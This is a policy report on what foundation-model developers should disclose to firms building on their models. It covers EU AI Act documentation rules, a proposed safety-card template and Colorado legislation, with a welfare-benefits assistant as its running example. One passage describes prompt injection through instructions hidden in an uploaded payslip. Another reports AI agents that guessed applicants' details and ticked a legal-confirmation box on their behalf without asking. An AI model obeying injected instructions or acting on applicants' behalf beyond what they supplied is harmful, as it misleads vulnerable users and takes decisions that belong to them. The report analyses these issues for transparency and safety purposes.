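# What Safety Information Foundation Model Developers Should Owe the Firms That Build on Their Models

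## How AI models reach deployers, and what deployers cannot see

A foundation model is a large AI model that firms can build into many different products. Training a leading one takes so much data and computing power that only a few companies do it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Thousands of other firms use these models to build products such as customer-service chatbots, coding tools and software that sorts job applications. A firm that builds on a model usually knows far less about it than the company that trained it, but customers complain to that firm when something goes wrong. Policymakers, lawyers and the companies themselves disagree about how much of what developers know about their models they should have to share with the firms that use them.

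The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. A deployer, here, is any firm that builds the model into a product or service, or runs it in its own work. Deployers get access to a model in one of three ways. The simplest is an API, an online interface through which their software sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back. They can also go through a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which hosts models from several developers and resells access. Or they can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) anyone can copy and run. End users see only the finished product. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats the arrangement as a network of organisations, in which "upstream" means closer to the origin of a path and "downstream" means closer to its end. The network also has loops, since a cloud company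 may rent computers to a developer and then resell that developer's model.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, divides the roles differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "deployer" as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A "provider" develops a system and offers it under its own name, and a "downstream provider" is a provider whose system contains an AI model. If a software house builds a hiring tool on another company's model and sells it to a hospital, the hospital is a deployer under the Act and the software house is a downstream provider. In the wider sense both are deployers, which suits this report's question because neither trained the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds a further role, the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further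 on specialised data, and notes that one company can hold several roles at once.

### What a benefits firm can find out for itself

Suppose a firm rents a model through the developer's API to run an assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits and fills in and files application forms for its users. The firm has added its own written instructions, a searchable store of official rules, and a tool that operates the application websites. Mistakes here are expensive for people with little money. Propel makes products for people on SNAP, the main American food-aid programme. Its *Building a SNAP LLM eval* gives, as an example of harmful output, an answer that tells an eligible person they are ineligible.

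The firm can learn a good deal by running evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a stated method and result. *Public Benefits Bench*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, is a thorough example in this field. Vals AI wrote 459 scenarios about SNAP and had policy experts validate the marking criteria. In a June 2026 study, it ran each model under four conditions. The average score was 28.2% when models had to answer a single question with no web access, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% when they could ask follow-up questions, and 58.4% with both. Most of the gain came from letting the model ask follow-up questions, and the deployer decides whether its product does that.

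Testing also reveals failure modes, which are recurring ways a model goes wrong under identifiable conditions. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* tested two consumer AI agents, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, by having them fill in the online forms in California and Florida without submitting them. The made-up applicant's phone number had one digit too many, and both agents entered the first ten digits. Claude Cowork had identified the error but did not ask about it. Both agents also guessed household facts they had not been given and ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal statement. Propel describes this as an exploratory test, not a reproducible evaluation, so it doesn't show how often these errors occur. Our firm could still use it to decide which errors to look for, then count them over a few hundred forms of its own.

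Clean test results cannot rule out rare failures, though. Suppose the firm runs *n* independent test cases and sees no failures. The highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. With 459 clean cases, *p* could be as high as 0.65%. Over 100,000 conversations, about 650 people could then get a harmful answer, assuming the test questions resemble the real ones. A developer that hears from thousands of customers has a much better chance of noticing a rare failure.

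A test result for one model does not necessarily hold for its successor. On the Vals AI leaderboard of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 came first with 76.93%, while the later Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.51%, and the newer and cheaper GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%. With only a few hundred questions, chance may explain part of the gap between the Claude models, but it is less likely to explain the roughly ten-point gap between the OpenAI models. A firm that switched to the newer model because it was newer could well have made its assistant worse at benefits questions, and would have found out only by rerunning its tests.

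### What stays with the developer

A firm cannot find out some of what the developer knows, however much it spends. The clearest example is how the model was trained, including which data the developer used, what behaviour the later stages of training rewarded, and why. The benefits firm can see that its assistant guesses when it should ask, but not whether this habit comes from the model's training or whether a better instruction would fix it permanently. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through this problem with an Italian bank and a hiring system in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They wrote 488 questions to guide a builder in gathering evidence that such a system meets EU rules, and concluded that a builder using a closed model may be able to produce some of that evidence only if the model's supplier releases information.

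Deployers also cannot see incidents at other customers. If an assistant at a housing agency has been inventing filing deadlines, and the developer has traced the fault to the model, the benefits firm's assistant has the same fault, but the firm has no way of hearing about it.

The firm could in principle repeat some of the developer's internal tests, but not all of them. Developers test versions that nobody outside can use, including ones with the safeguards removed, and a paying customer cannot switch the safeguards off. Developers do publish some results in a model card, which describes a model, its tests and its limits, and is usually called a "system card" when it also covers the surrounding safeguards. By Teichmann's account, a standard card gives the intended uses, scores on standard tests, known risks and failure modes, and advice on safe use. The card may not describe the model that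 a customer is renting, however. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and found none that gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering through the API was the one in the published evaluation.

The list also includes attacks that have worked. For example, someone might hide instructions in a payslip so that an assistant reading the file obeys them instead of its owner. Our firm could hire people to try such attacks, and they would find some that work, but it would be paying to rediscover what the developer may already have on file. This is also the riskiest item on the list to share, because a record of working attacks is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

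Finally, deployers learn of a developer's planned changes only after they are made, if at all. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced a month of complaints about worse answers to three separate changes affecting its coding product, its office assistant and its toolkit for building agents. The plain API was unaffected. So a benefits firm that had built its form-filler with the toolkit might have seen it get worse, while a competitor calling the API directly would have noticed nothing. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall followed one DeepSeek model name, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a customer who never touched its code was using a series of different models. Some developers offer dated versions that stay fixed, and a careful deployer will use those, but they are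 available only until the developer retires them.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), which drew on interviews and a survey, lists poor documentation among the biggest challenges for people who build on other people's models. But developers also lack information about how their models are used. The developer does not know how a county office reschedules a missed interview, or that an assistant does far better when it asks questions. Any duty to inform has to account for the possibility that the developer does not know which of its facts matter to a benefits firm.

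### When other companies stand in between

So far the firm has dealt with the developer directly. Often it would not. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sets out three longer arrangements in a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series.)

Some firms reach a model through another company's general-purpose product, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which is built on OpenAI's GPT. A benefits firm that built on such a product might have no contract with the model's developer, and its supplier might not have full information about the model either. The firm's tests would also be harder to interpret. If its assistant refused to discuss a disability claim, the cause could be the model or a filter the supplier had added.

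Schnurr's cloud scenario puts a reseller in that position, and adds further training on the customer's data and a constantly changing document store. Resellers also make their own decisions about how to offer a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model behaves differently on the two services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Hosts may also store a model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save money, which can alter its answers, and only one of the seven hosts in the sample disclosed the precision of each model. Even a perfect test report from the developer would leave out all of this.

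The last arrangement involves several models and outside web services. For example, the benefits firm might buy an agent in which one model reads the payslips, another works out eligibility, a third fills in the form, and a search engine supplies the current rules. Schnurr observes that such parts can interact to produce behaviour, and therefore risks, that none of the models has alone. The firm may not know who all the suppliers are. The search company may not know that its results feed into a benefits claim, because the connection exists only while the agent is running.

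Schnurr proposes that information follow the contracts. Each supplier is responsible to its direct customer and collects what it needs from its own suppliers. This is workable and spares the benefits firm from negotiating with companies it has never heard of, but the firm learns a fact only if every company along the way asks for it and passes it on. Schnurr concedes that the AI Act includes little about relationships between suppliers further up the chain.

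A firm that downloads an open-weight model avoids most of the intermediaries. The model stays fixed unless the firm changes it, and the firm can examine its internals, for example to measure which parts of an applicant's file drive an answer. But the firm still does not learn how the developer trained the model or what problems it has had elsewhere. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) adds that the software around an open model can remain closed, and that each company typically sees only the parts it manages. When documentation is thin, people who reuse models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, test the models themselves or give up on them. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) quotes one who said that if doubts remain, "I avoid using the model for production-like reuse". Giving up is reasonable for a hobbyist with many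 alternatives, but harder for a firm that has spent a year building on one model.

### Compelled disclosure, and the positions on it

Competition law has dealt with a similar imbalance through interoperability remedies, which are orders that make a dominant firm disclose or open the technical interfaces others need to work with its products. The best-known American case obliged Microsoft to document the protocols Windows computers use to exchange messages. It is a useful precedent because a court made a reluctant company write accurate technical documents for outsiders, including competitors, and someone then had to check their accuracy. The parallel is imperfect because a checker can find errors in a protocol document by comparing it with the running software, whereas "the model rarely invents deadlines" is a claim about frequency, and whether it holds depends on who is asking and how.

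There are four main positions on what AI developers should have to tell deployers. The first is that a short list of required facts, the same for every deployer, is enough. The second, and most demanding, is that developers owe deployers full safety documentation, covering evaluations, known failure modes, observed behaviour, and notice of changes. The third is that contracts between the companies should settle disclosure, with liability for harm giving developers a reason to share information. The fourth is that the most sensitive findings, above all working attacks, should go to regulators and auditors rather than to thousands of deployers.

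## The view that a short required list is enough

On this view, the law should require every developer to hand over a short list of facts, chiefly those a firm needs to connect a model to its own software, and leave the rest to questions from customers. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for foundation models, follow this approach. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules ensure that firms building on a model have "sufficient information", which the Commission lists as intended tasks and use policies, technical specifications, integration requirements and facts about the data.

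The first argument for a short required list is that it takes developers little work to meet. A developer writes one document per model, keeps it current and gives the same text to everybody. The European Commission also promises "reduced administrative burden" and more predictable enforcement to developers that sign its voluntary Code of Practice, which provides a form for the listed information.

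A fixed list also treats customers equally. A three-person benefits firm gets the same document as a bank, without having to negotiate for it. The list protects trade secrets too, because some of a developer's customers are also competitors that would like to know the details of how it trained a model.

Supporters can also argue that a short list makes sense because developers don't know each customer's particular needs. A developer can write down what all customers need, then answer the benefits firm's question about benefits when the firm asks.

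### A broad aim and a minimum list

The Act requires more than the list in Annex XII. Under Article 53(1)(b), developers must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system (European Commission, *Article 53*, text as consolidated on 27 July 2026). The documentation must include at least the items in Annex XII, but it must also give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers may still protect their intellectual property and trade secrets.

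Since both requirements apply, a developer could supply every item on the list and still fall short if its customers had no idea of the model's limits. Our benefits firm could argue that nobody understands the model's limitations without knowing that it invents filing deadlines. That seems to me the natural reading, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative one.

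The article mentions only firms' obligations under the Act, but Recital 101, the passage in the Act's preamble that explains this rule, refers to obligations under the Act "or other regulations" (the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints the two side by side). A benefits firm handles payslips and medical details, so much of its legal exposure comes from data protection law, which the article's wording leaves out.

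The European Commission's *Annex XII* page sets out the minimum. Developers must describe:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy, which is the developer's list of forbidden or restricted uses;
- the release date, the methods of distribution and the licence;
- how the model works with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions;
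- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the types, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools;
- the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, its origin and how the developer curated it.

The word "testing" in the last item refers to the data used in the tests. Annex XII has no item for test results, known failure modes or the model's behavior.

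Developers also owe the document only to downstream providers, so the software house that sells the hiring tool is entitled to it, but the hospital that bought the tool is not.

### What the form passes on

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns the annexes into a form. Each row of the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has a box each for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), national authorities and downstream providers, and a cross marks who the information is for. Developers should give downstream providers their part without waiting for a request, but authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks.

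| Part of the form | For firms that build on the model | For authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer's name, model and version names, release dates, parent models | Evidence that the model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint of its files |
| Properties | Architecture in about 20 words, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, a size range | Number of parameters, design specifications and the reasons for them |
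| Distribution | Ways to get access, type of licence, list of any extra material released | Full list of channels in the EU, link to the licence |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable or unsuitable kinds of system, integration means, required hardware and software | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | Stages and methods, what the developer optimised the model for, reasons for the main choices |
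| Data | Types, broad sources, curation methods | How the developer obtained and selected it, its amount and scope, measures against unsuitable data and against bias |
| Computing power and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation and energy use |

The claim that a short list costs developers little is well supported here. Most of the rows for downstream providers need a date, a name or a ticked box. The recommended lengths of the descriptive rows add up to about 1,100 words, which any company able to train a large model can write without difficulty. The descriptions that only authorities can obtain add up to about 2,000.

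Some of these facts would help the benefits firm. The maximum input size determines how many payslips and pages of official rules the assistant can read at once. The use policy might forbid automated decisions about welfare, and the firm is better off learning this before it builds the product. If two rival models were built from the same model, switching from one to the other may not get rid of a fault.

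But the firm would still not know why its assistant guesses at missing facts. It also would not know what the developer did about bias, which matters a good deal if some of its users write in a second language. Authorities can ask for evidence that a model is authentic, but the list does not entitle the firm to that evidence, even though the firm has to worry about silent changes to the model it rents.

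The form has no row for test results, failure modes or observed behaviour. The closest is the row on kinds of system, where a developer may warn firms about those its model should not be built into, but the instructions let it list only the suitable kinds instead. Another row covers extra material such as evaluation code, if the developer has released any, so a firm might learn that it can rerun a test without learning the score. Two models could have identical forms, apart from their names and dates, even if one invents a deadline in one conversation out of fifty and the other never does.

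### Where the test results go

Article 53(1)(a) requires the technical documentation that a developer keeps for the AI Office to cover the model's testing process and evaluation results. Article 53(1)(b) does not repeat this wording.

The detail is in the second section of Annex XI, which applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. According to the text reproduced on the *Annex XI* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, these developers must describe their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and later adaptations such as fine-tuning. This is close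 to what the benefits firm would want to read, and the AI Office can get it on request.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) included rows for evaluation results and adversarial testing of systemic-risk models in the same form as everything else. The Commission's final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves those rows out of the form and covers both items in its separate Safety and Security chapter.

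This weakens the argument from cost where it matters most. The developer of a leading model has to write up its evaluations anyway, so sharing them adds only the expense of editing. Supporters of the short list have a stronger argument about secrecy, since a document fit for one regulator may not be fit for thousands of companies. Even so, the Code already obliges every recipient to keep the information confidential and protect it against cyberattack, so its drafters evidently thought that developers could trust customers with some confidential facts. It is unclear how well thousands of firms would keep to that duty, and I would not expect it to do much to protect a list of working attacks.

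### Fourteen days to answer

Developers that sign the Code fill the gap by promising to answer questions. Measure 1.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page reproduces, requires them to publish contact details for downstream providers. They must also supply additional information on request, within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days, except in "exceptional circumstances", which the measure does not define.

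Under this promise, trade secrets stay protected, and the information must be necessary for the firm to have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system "and" to comply with its obligations under the AI Act. If "and" means that either purpose is enough, the promise is generous. If a request must serve both purposes, a firm with few obligations has little basis for making one.

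The March draft committed developers to providing the additional information without being asked, but only "in a timely manner". The final version gave deployers a deadline but removed the commitment to provide the information unasked.

Now move the benefits firm to an EU country and let it write to its developer. Its questions might fare as follows.

A firm building a form-filling assistant might ask how the model behaves when a form requires information the applicant has not supplied. The question is plainly about a limitation and relevant to the firm's product, so the developer should answer it if it has ever looked into the matter.

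If a firm asks why the model guesses, the answer would involve how the developer trained it, and the form reserves that information for authorities. The developer could plausibly refuse to answer on grounds of trade secrecy and offer a workaround instead, which might be enough in practice.

A firm might ask the developer whether other customers have reported invented deadlines. The developer would have to protect those customers' confidences, but it could confirm the fault without naming anyone. I think the firm has a good claim to an answer.

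*Which hidden instructions in uploaded documents have worked?* The firm can expect general advice on defences and probably no examples.

If a firm asks what changed last month, the developer may not be able to answer within 14 days. Anthropic needed about a month to trace the complaints about its coding product. Even if the developer already knows the cause, a firm that takes two weeks to notice a decline and waits 14 days for a reply has given four weeks of worse advice. Measure 1.1 commits developers to updating their documentation when its contents change, including for new versions of the same model, and to keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years. But a decline in the quality of benefits advice doesn't change any of the rows that the firm receives, so it wouldn't prompt an update.

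The firm may also have little to comply with. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems with which public authorities judge eligibility for benefits, but a tool that helps applicants is probably outside it. According to the European Commission, a chatbot outside the high-risk class must tell people that they are not talking to a human, and most other AI systems have no requirements to meet. The firm needs nothing from the developer to put up that notice, so on the strict reading of "and", a developer could refuse to answer any of these questions. A firm selling a similar tool to a welfare office for deciding claims would be much better placed, because it could cite the full set of high-risk duties and Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with its suppliers. The duties for such systems begin only on 2 December 2027.

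Even a generous developer can answer only the questions it gets. If a model has been inventing deadlines at a housing agency, but the benefits firm has never seen it do so, the firm has no reason to ask about it. Measure 1.2 does not rule out asking for every known failure mode that bears on benefits advice or form-filling, and a sensible firm would do so on the first day. But the developer might reply with a link to its model card, and the firm could not tell whether anything was missing.

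Standard questions would help. A trade association for welfare software might draw up something like the 488 questions that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues wrote for hiring systems. But this solution undermines much of the case for a short list. A bank with a compliance department will send all 488 questions and the three-person firm may send none, so customers who started with equal documents end up with very unequal knowledge. Answering the questions also takes staff time. If 5,000 customers each send one serious question a year, and each takes two hours to answer, the total is 10,000 hours, or the full-time work of five or six people, many of them writing the same reply. Publishing the common answers once would take less time.

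I think the request procedure works best as a supplement, for matters specific to one customer's product. It works badly for faults that many customers share but none has the evidence to suspect.

### Developers and models outside the rules

Some developers owe their customers neither the document nor the answers. Article 53(2) exempts a model released under a free and open-source licence if anyone may use, modify and distribute it and the developer has published its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission says in its FAQ that the developer must also not charge for the model. Exempt developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities either, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

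The reasoning is that an open model is already transparent. This is fair for most of Annex XII, since anyone who downloads the files can read off the architecture, size and input format. It is much less convincing for the broad aim, because published parameters do not come with a list of failures, and a small firm would need a long time to find even the common ones.

Fine-tuning creates a less obvious gap. The Commission treats a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model only if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A fine-tuner above that threshold has to document only its own changes, and Article 53 requires no documentation from one below it. So if our benefits firm rents a large model that a small company below the threshold has adapted for welfare questions, the original developer's document describes a model that behaves differently,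 and the small company owes no document. Computing power seems a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model, since a modest amount of further training can change how it answers.

The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were on the market before the rules began. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

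Some developers did not sign the Code. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. A later version of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page names 21, including Anthropic and Mistral, and lists xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, a company may withdraw its signature at any time, though I don't know whether that explains the shorter list. Meta refused the whole Code, and no Chinese developer signed. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that Meta said the Code set Europe "down the wrong path" and that xAI called the parts it rejected "overreach".

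All of these companies must still comply with Article 53 if they sell in the EU, and must show the Commission some other adequate way of doing so. The 14-day deadline, however, exists only in the Code, so a firm building on a model from Meta, xAI or a Chinese laboratory can invoke the broad aim of Article 53(1)(b) but has no date by which to expect a reply. Many of the open-weight models that small firms can afford to run come from Meta and China, so this is a sizeable part of the market.

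A developer that signs the Code creates a separate risk for deployers. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act include a similar warning. But the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A developer that completes the form and answers requests for information can therefore expect the Commission to leave it alone, regardless of what its customers understand about the model. As a result, the minimum list may in practice become most of the developer's duty.

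### What the 2026 amendments left alone

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules and rewrote dozens of provisions, but it did not change Article 53 or Annexes XI and XII.

The new Article 25(2) does require some suppliers to describe failure modes. It applies when a company turns an existing AI *system* into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to score benefit claims. The original supplier must then tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant to the company's obligations, and give it targeted access for testing, unless the supplier has clearly stated that nobody may put its system to high-risk use. Legislators put this phrase into law for suppliers of finished systems in the same year that they left it out for developers of the models inside them. They can't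 have thought that describing failure modes was prohibitively burdensome in principle, although a system has a narrower range of uses than a model, so its supplier has fewer failures to describe.

The Commission could add failure modes to Annex XII without another such law. Under Article 53(6), it may amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments", and the 2026 amendments preserved that power. A change would take effect unless Parliament or the Council objected within three months, a period either could extend by three more.

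## The view that developers owe deployers full safety documentation

Adding failure modes to Annex XII would move EU law part of the way towards the most demanding of the four positions. Supporters of that position want the documents themselves, the methods behind each evaluation, the conditions that trigger each failure, and the origin of the model's safety training.

The reason is practical. Suppose the benefits firm learns that its model invents filing deadlines when it hasn't been given the date. The firm can fix most of the problem within a day by making its assistant quote dates only from the store of official rules. The developer can't do this, because it doesn't run the assistant. But the firm won't do it unless somebody tells it about the problem, and the developer is the most likely to know.

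Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), from Seoul National University, the Korean internet company Naver and Chung-Ang University, have worked the idea out in most detail. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, they object to safety sections that consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content" and leave out what the developer tested and when the safeguards fail. They want developers to provide "concrete, checkable disclosures about observed behavior" and to name the other models that shaped the one they are releasing. Without those names, a deployer can't tell whether a model's refusal behaviour comes from its own developer or from somebody else's system, which they call the "hidden heritage problem". *Building Trust* (2024), a paper on the security and safety of AI models, proposes making evaluation data and the other fields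 of a model card "required elements", with a preference for standardised safety tests.

Chae and colleagues favour self-regulation over a legal duty, although their survey of 500 model cards found no link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation. If customer demand doesn't lead developers to write good documentation, probably only compulsion would.

### Why a deployer's own tests miss rare failures

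If a model fails once in 1,000 calls, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is 0.999^*n*. A firm that runs 1,000 tests therefore has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. By the 3/*n* approximation, the firm would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Checking 3,000 conversations at five minutes each takes 250 hours, more than six weeks' work for one person, and a careful firm would repeat the work whenever the model changed. The result would still be crude, because the firm should expect about three failures, and three failures in 3,000 tests are consistent with a true rate anywhere between roughly 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 340. If the model has twenty unrelated faults, each occurring once in 1,000 calls, 3,000 tests have about a 36% chance of finding all twenty.

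If a model handles a million calls a day, a fault that occurs once in every 1,000 calls will occur about 1,000 times a day. Even if customers notice and report only one in a thousand of those cases, the developer will get about one report a day. It makes little sense for 5,000 customers to run 3,000 tests each, 15 million in all, to find a fault that has already been reported to the developer.

This argument is weak because a developer can handle a model's traffic without learning of the faults in it. An invented deadline looks like a real one until an applicant misses the real date, and the applicant will probably blame the firm or the welfare office. A developer may also have promised business customers not to read their conversations. So the claim that the developer already knows is convincing for faults that users can see, such as a form that won't submit, but less so for plausible wrong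 answers. For wrong answers, the developer's advantage is that it can run one large test for everybody.

Knowing what triggers a fault helps a firm even more than knowing how often it occurs. Suppose the fault arises only when an applicant has seasonal income, as one in 100 does, and that the model then gets the answer wrong one time in ten. The model still fails once in 1,000 calls overall. But a firm that knows the trigger can test only seasonal incomes, and 29 tests give it a 95% chance of seeing the fault, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. It can also check fairly quickly whether its fix works. If it knew only the rate, it would need thousands of tests.

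### The safety card template

Chae and colleagues turn their argument into a form called the "safety card", which has nine parts numbered 0 to 8. Part 0 sets the scope. The card records what the developer knew about safety at release, and it is not a guarantee or a substitute for the user's own checks.

In Part 1, the developer gives the model's name, version, size and approximate training computation, ticks the tools the model can use (such as a web browser), and lists intended and discouraged uses. The developer also ticks its assumptions about deployment, for example that others will fine-tune the model.

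In Part 2, the heritage section, the developer names the base model and any other model that influenced the new one, then ticks how it did so. The developer may have trained on text that the other model wrote, copied its preferences, or used it to score answers. It also enters the share of training data that came from such sources. In the sample entry, the developer trained on text that Google's Gemini 3.5 helped to generate, and warns that the model's safety behaviour may reflect influences that nobody can fully verify.

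Part 3 covers alignment, the training that makes a model follow its developer's rules. A table lists seven stages, from training on example answers to filtering the finished model's output. The developer marks which stages it used and, for the main training stages, whether people or AI models supplied the feedback. If an AI model did the scoring, the developer names it and gives the proportion of its judgements that people checked. The developer also records who did the red-teaming, or adversarial testing, and whether it continued after release.

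Part 4, the longest, covers observed behaviour. The developer describes how the model responds to a direct harmful request, a paraphrased one, a role-play, a conversation that escalates over several turns, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the safeguards). The sample entry for a direct request is "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". Below the table, the developer gives the number of tests, the date, and whether a person or another model judged the answers. Other boxes cover medical, legal and financial advice, self-harm, child safety, hidden instructions and bias. For open-weight models, the developer also estimates the minimum effort needed to remove the safeguards.

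Part 5, for scores on standard safety tests, is optional. Chae and colleagues put "Provenance over Benchmarks" because they think a score means little to someone who doesn't know which systems shaped the model. In part 6 the developer is told to "be specific" in listing known failure modes, and also lists everything it did not test or tested too little. Part 7 is a warning to anyone who modifies the model that the card covers only the original release and that they must update or replace the card. Part 8 links the card to the licence and the acceptable use policy, requires the developer to explain any conflict between them, and ends with a contact for safety concerns and the date of the next review.

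Parts 3 and 6 would give the benefits firm information that the EU form leaves out. But Chae and colleagues designed the card for open-weight models. They exclude closed models that a developer hosts itself, because such a developer can enforce its use policy by technical means. This is a good reason to worry less about misuse of a hosted model, but it doesn't address the benefits firm's problem, which is that the model gives wrong answers to honest users.

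Part 4 has the same emphasis, since most of its boxes concern people trying to extract something harmful. A model's tendency to guess at household income would appear only in the open box in part 6, if the developer thought to mention it. Making the numbers in part 5 optional is also a problem for rare failures, because without a rate the firm can't tell whether to expect a named fault weekly or once a decade. The card has no place for change notices, which is reasonable for a file that stays unchanged on the firm's own computers but not for a rented model.

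### A sample document for the benefits assistant

The table adapts the card to a rented model. Every entry is invented, as are the developer and its model, "version 4.1".

| Item | Useful entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and method | We ran 1,200 scripted conversations about food aid, half in English and half in Spanish, with web search off. Two caseworkers marked each answer. The model told an eligible applicant that they were ineligible in 31 conversations (2.6%; 95% range 1.8% to 3.6%). Version 4.1, September 2026. | The model achieves leading scores on a wide range of benchmarks. |
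| Known failure mode and trigger | The model sometimes invents a filing deadline when a user asks for one and no document supplies it. It did so in 14 of 400 such questions (3.5%). After we added an instruction to admit that it does not know the date, it did so in 2 of 400. | The model may produce harmful content. |
| Observed behaviour | We gave the model a web browser and 500 application forms, each with one required answer missing. It asked the user in 402 cases, left the box empty in 40 and guessed in 58. | The model aims to ask for clarification where appropriate. |
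| Origin of safety training | People wrote and rated the examples on medicine and self-harm. Another company's model rated the rest, and people checked 5% of its ratings. All the examples were in English. Nobody with experience of welfare benefits took part. | We used human feedback and other advanced safety techniques. |
| Change notice | On 2 November, version 4.2 will replace 4.1 under the name "latest". In the form test it guessed in 21 cases, down from 58. It refused to discuss disability in 19 of 300 conversations, up from 4. Version 4.1 will stay available under its dated name until 2 May 2027. | We have made improvements to quality and safety. |
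| Gaps | We have not tested scanned payslips, conversations of more than 40 turns, or languages other than English and Spanish. | Customers are responsible for their own testing. |

The useful entries in safety documentation could turn out to be wrong, and a firm could check them if it had the test questions and settings the developer used. The useless entries could all be true, but they would be just as true of a rival's model, and no test could disprove most of them.

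They also change what the firm does. If it handles 10,000 conversations a month and users in 300 of them ask for a date that its documents don't contain, a 3.5% failure rate would produce ten or eleven invented deadlines a month. With the extra instruction, the expected number falls to one or two, though 2 failures in 400 are compatible with a rate as high as 1.8%, so five a month is still possible. The change notice gives the firm a reason to stay on version 4.1 until it has looked into the refusals about disability. Since the safety training was all in English, the firm should also test its Spanish conversations more thoroughly. The evaluation entry could be better too, because a single figure for both languages might hide a much higher rate in Spanish.

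Few developers will run 1,200 conversations about food aid. But two of the most useful entries, on missing dates and missing answers, describe general model behaviors that matter as much to a bank or a housing agency, and a developer can test for them without knowing anything about welfare.

### Colorado's attempt to require it

Colorado came closest to writing such a duty into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or essential government services. Developers had to use reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination and give deployers a specified set of documents. They could withhold trade secrets, information that other laws protect, and anything whose disclosure would create a security risk to themselves.

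The Act never took effect. Its replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, was signed in May 2026 and has a shorter list.

| What deployers receive | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Purpose, intended benefits and outputs, foreseeable uses, known harmful uses | Intended uses, known harmful uses |
| Limitations | Known or reasonably foreseeable ones, including risks of discrimination | Known ones, including when not to use the system |
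| Training data | Summary of types, plus the checks on sources and bias | Categories, as far as the developer knows them |
| Evaluation | How the developer tested performance and dealt with discrimination before release | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Measures against foreseeable discrimination | Nothing |
| Instructions | How to use and monitor the system, and how not to | How to use and monitor it, and how people should review its output |
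| The deployer's own duties | Whatever it needs for an assessment of the system's impact | Whatever it needs for its notices to consumers, and a warning if the developer withholds any of it |
| Newly found risks | Notice of discrimination risks within 90 days, with a copy to the attorney general | Notice of changes to the stated limitations, within a reasonable time |
| Changes to the system | Update to a public summary within 90 days | Direct notice of material updates, within a reasonable time |

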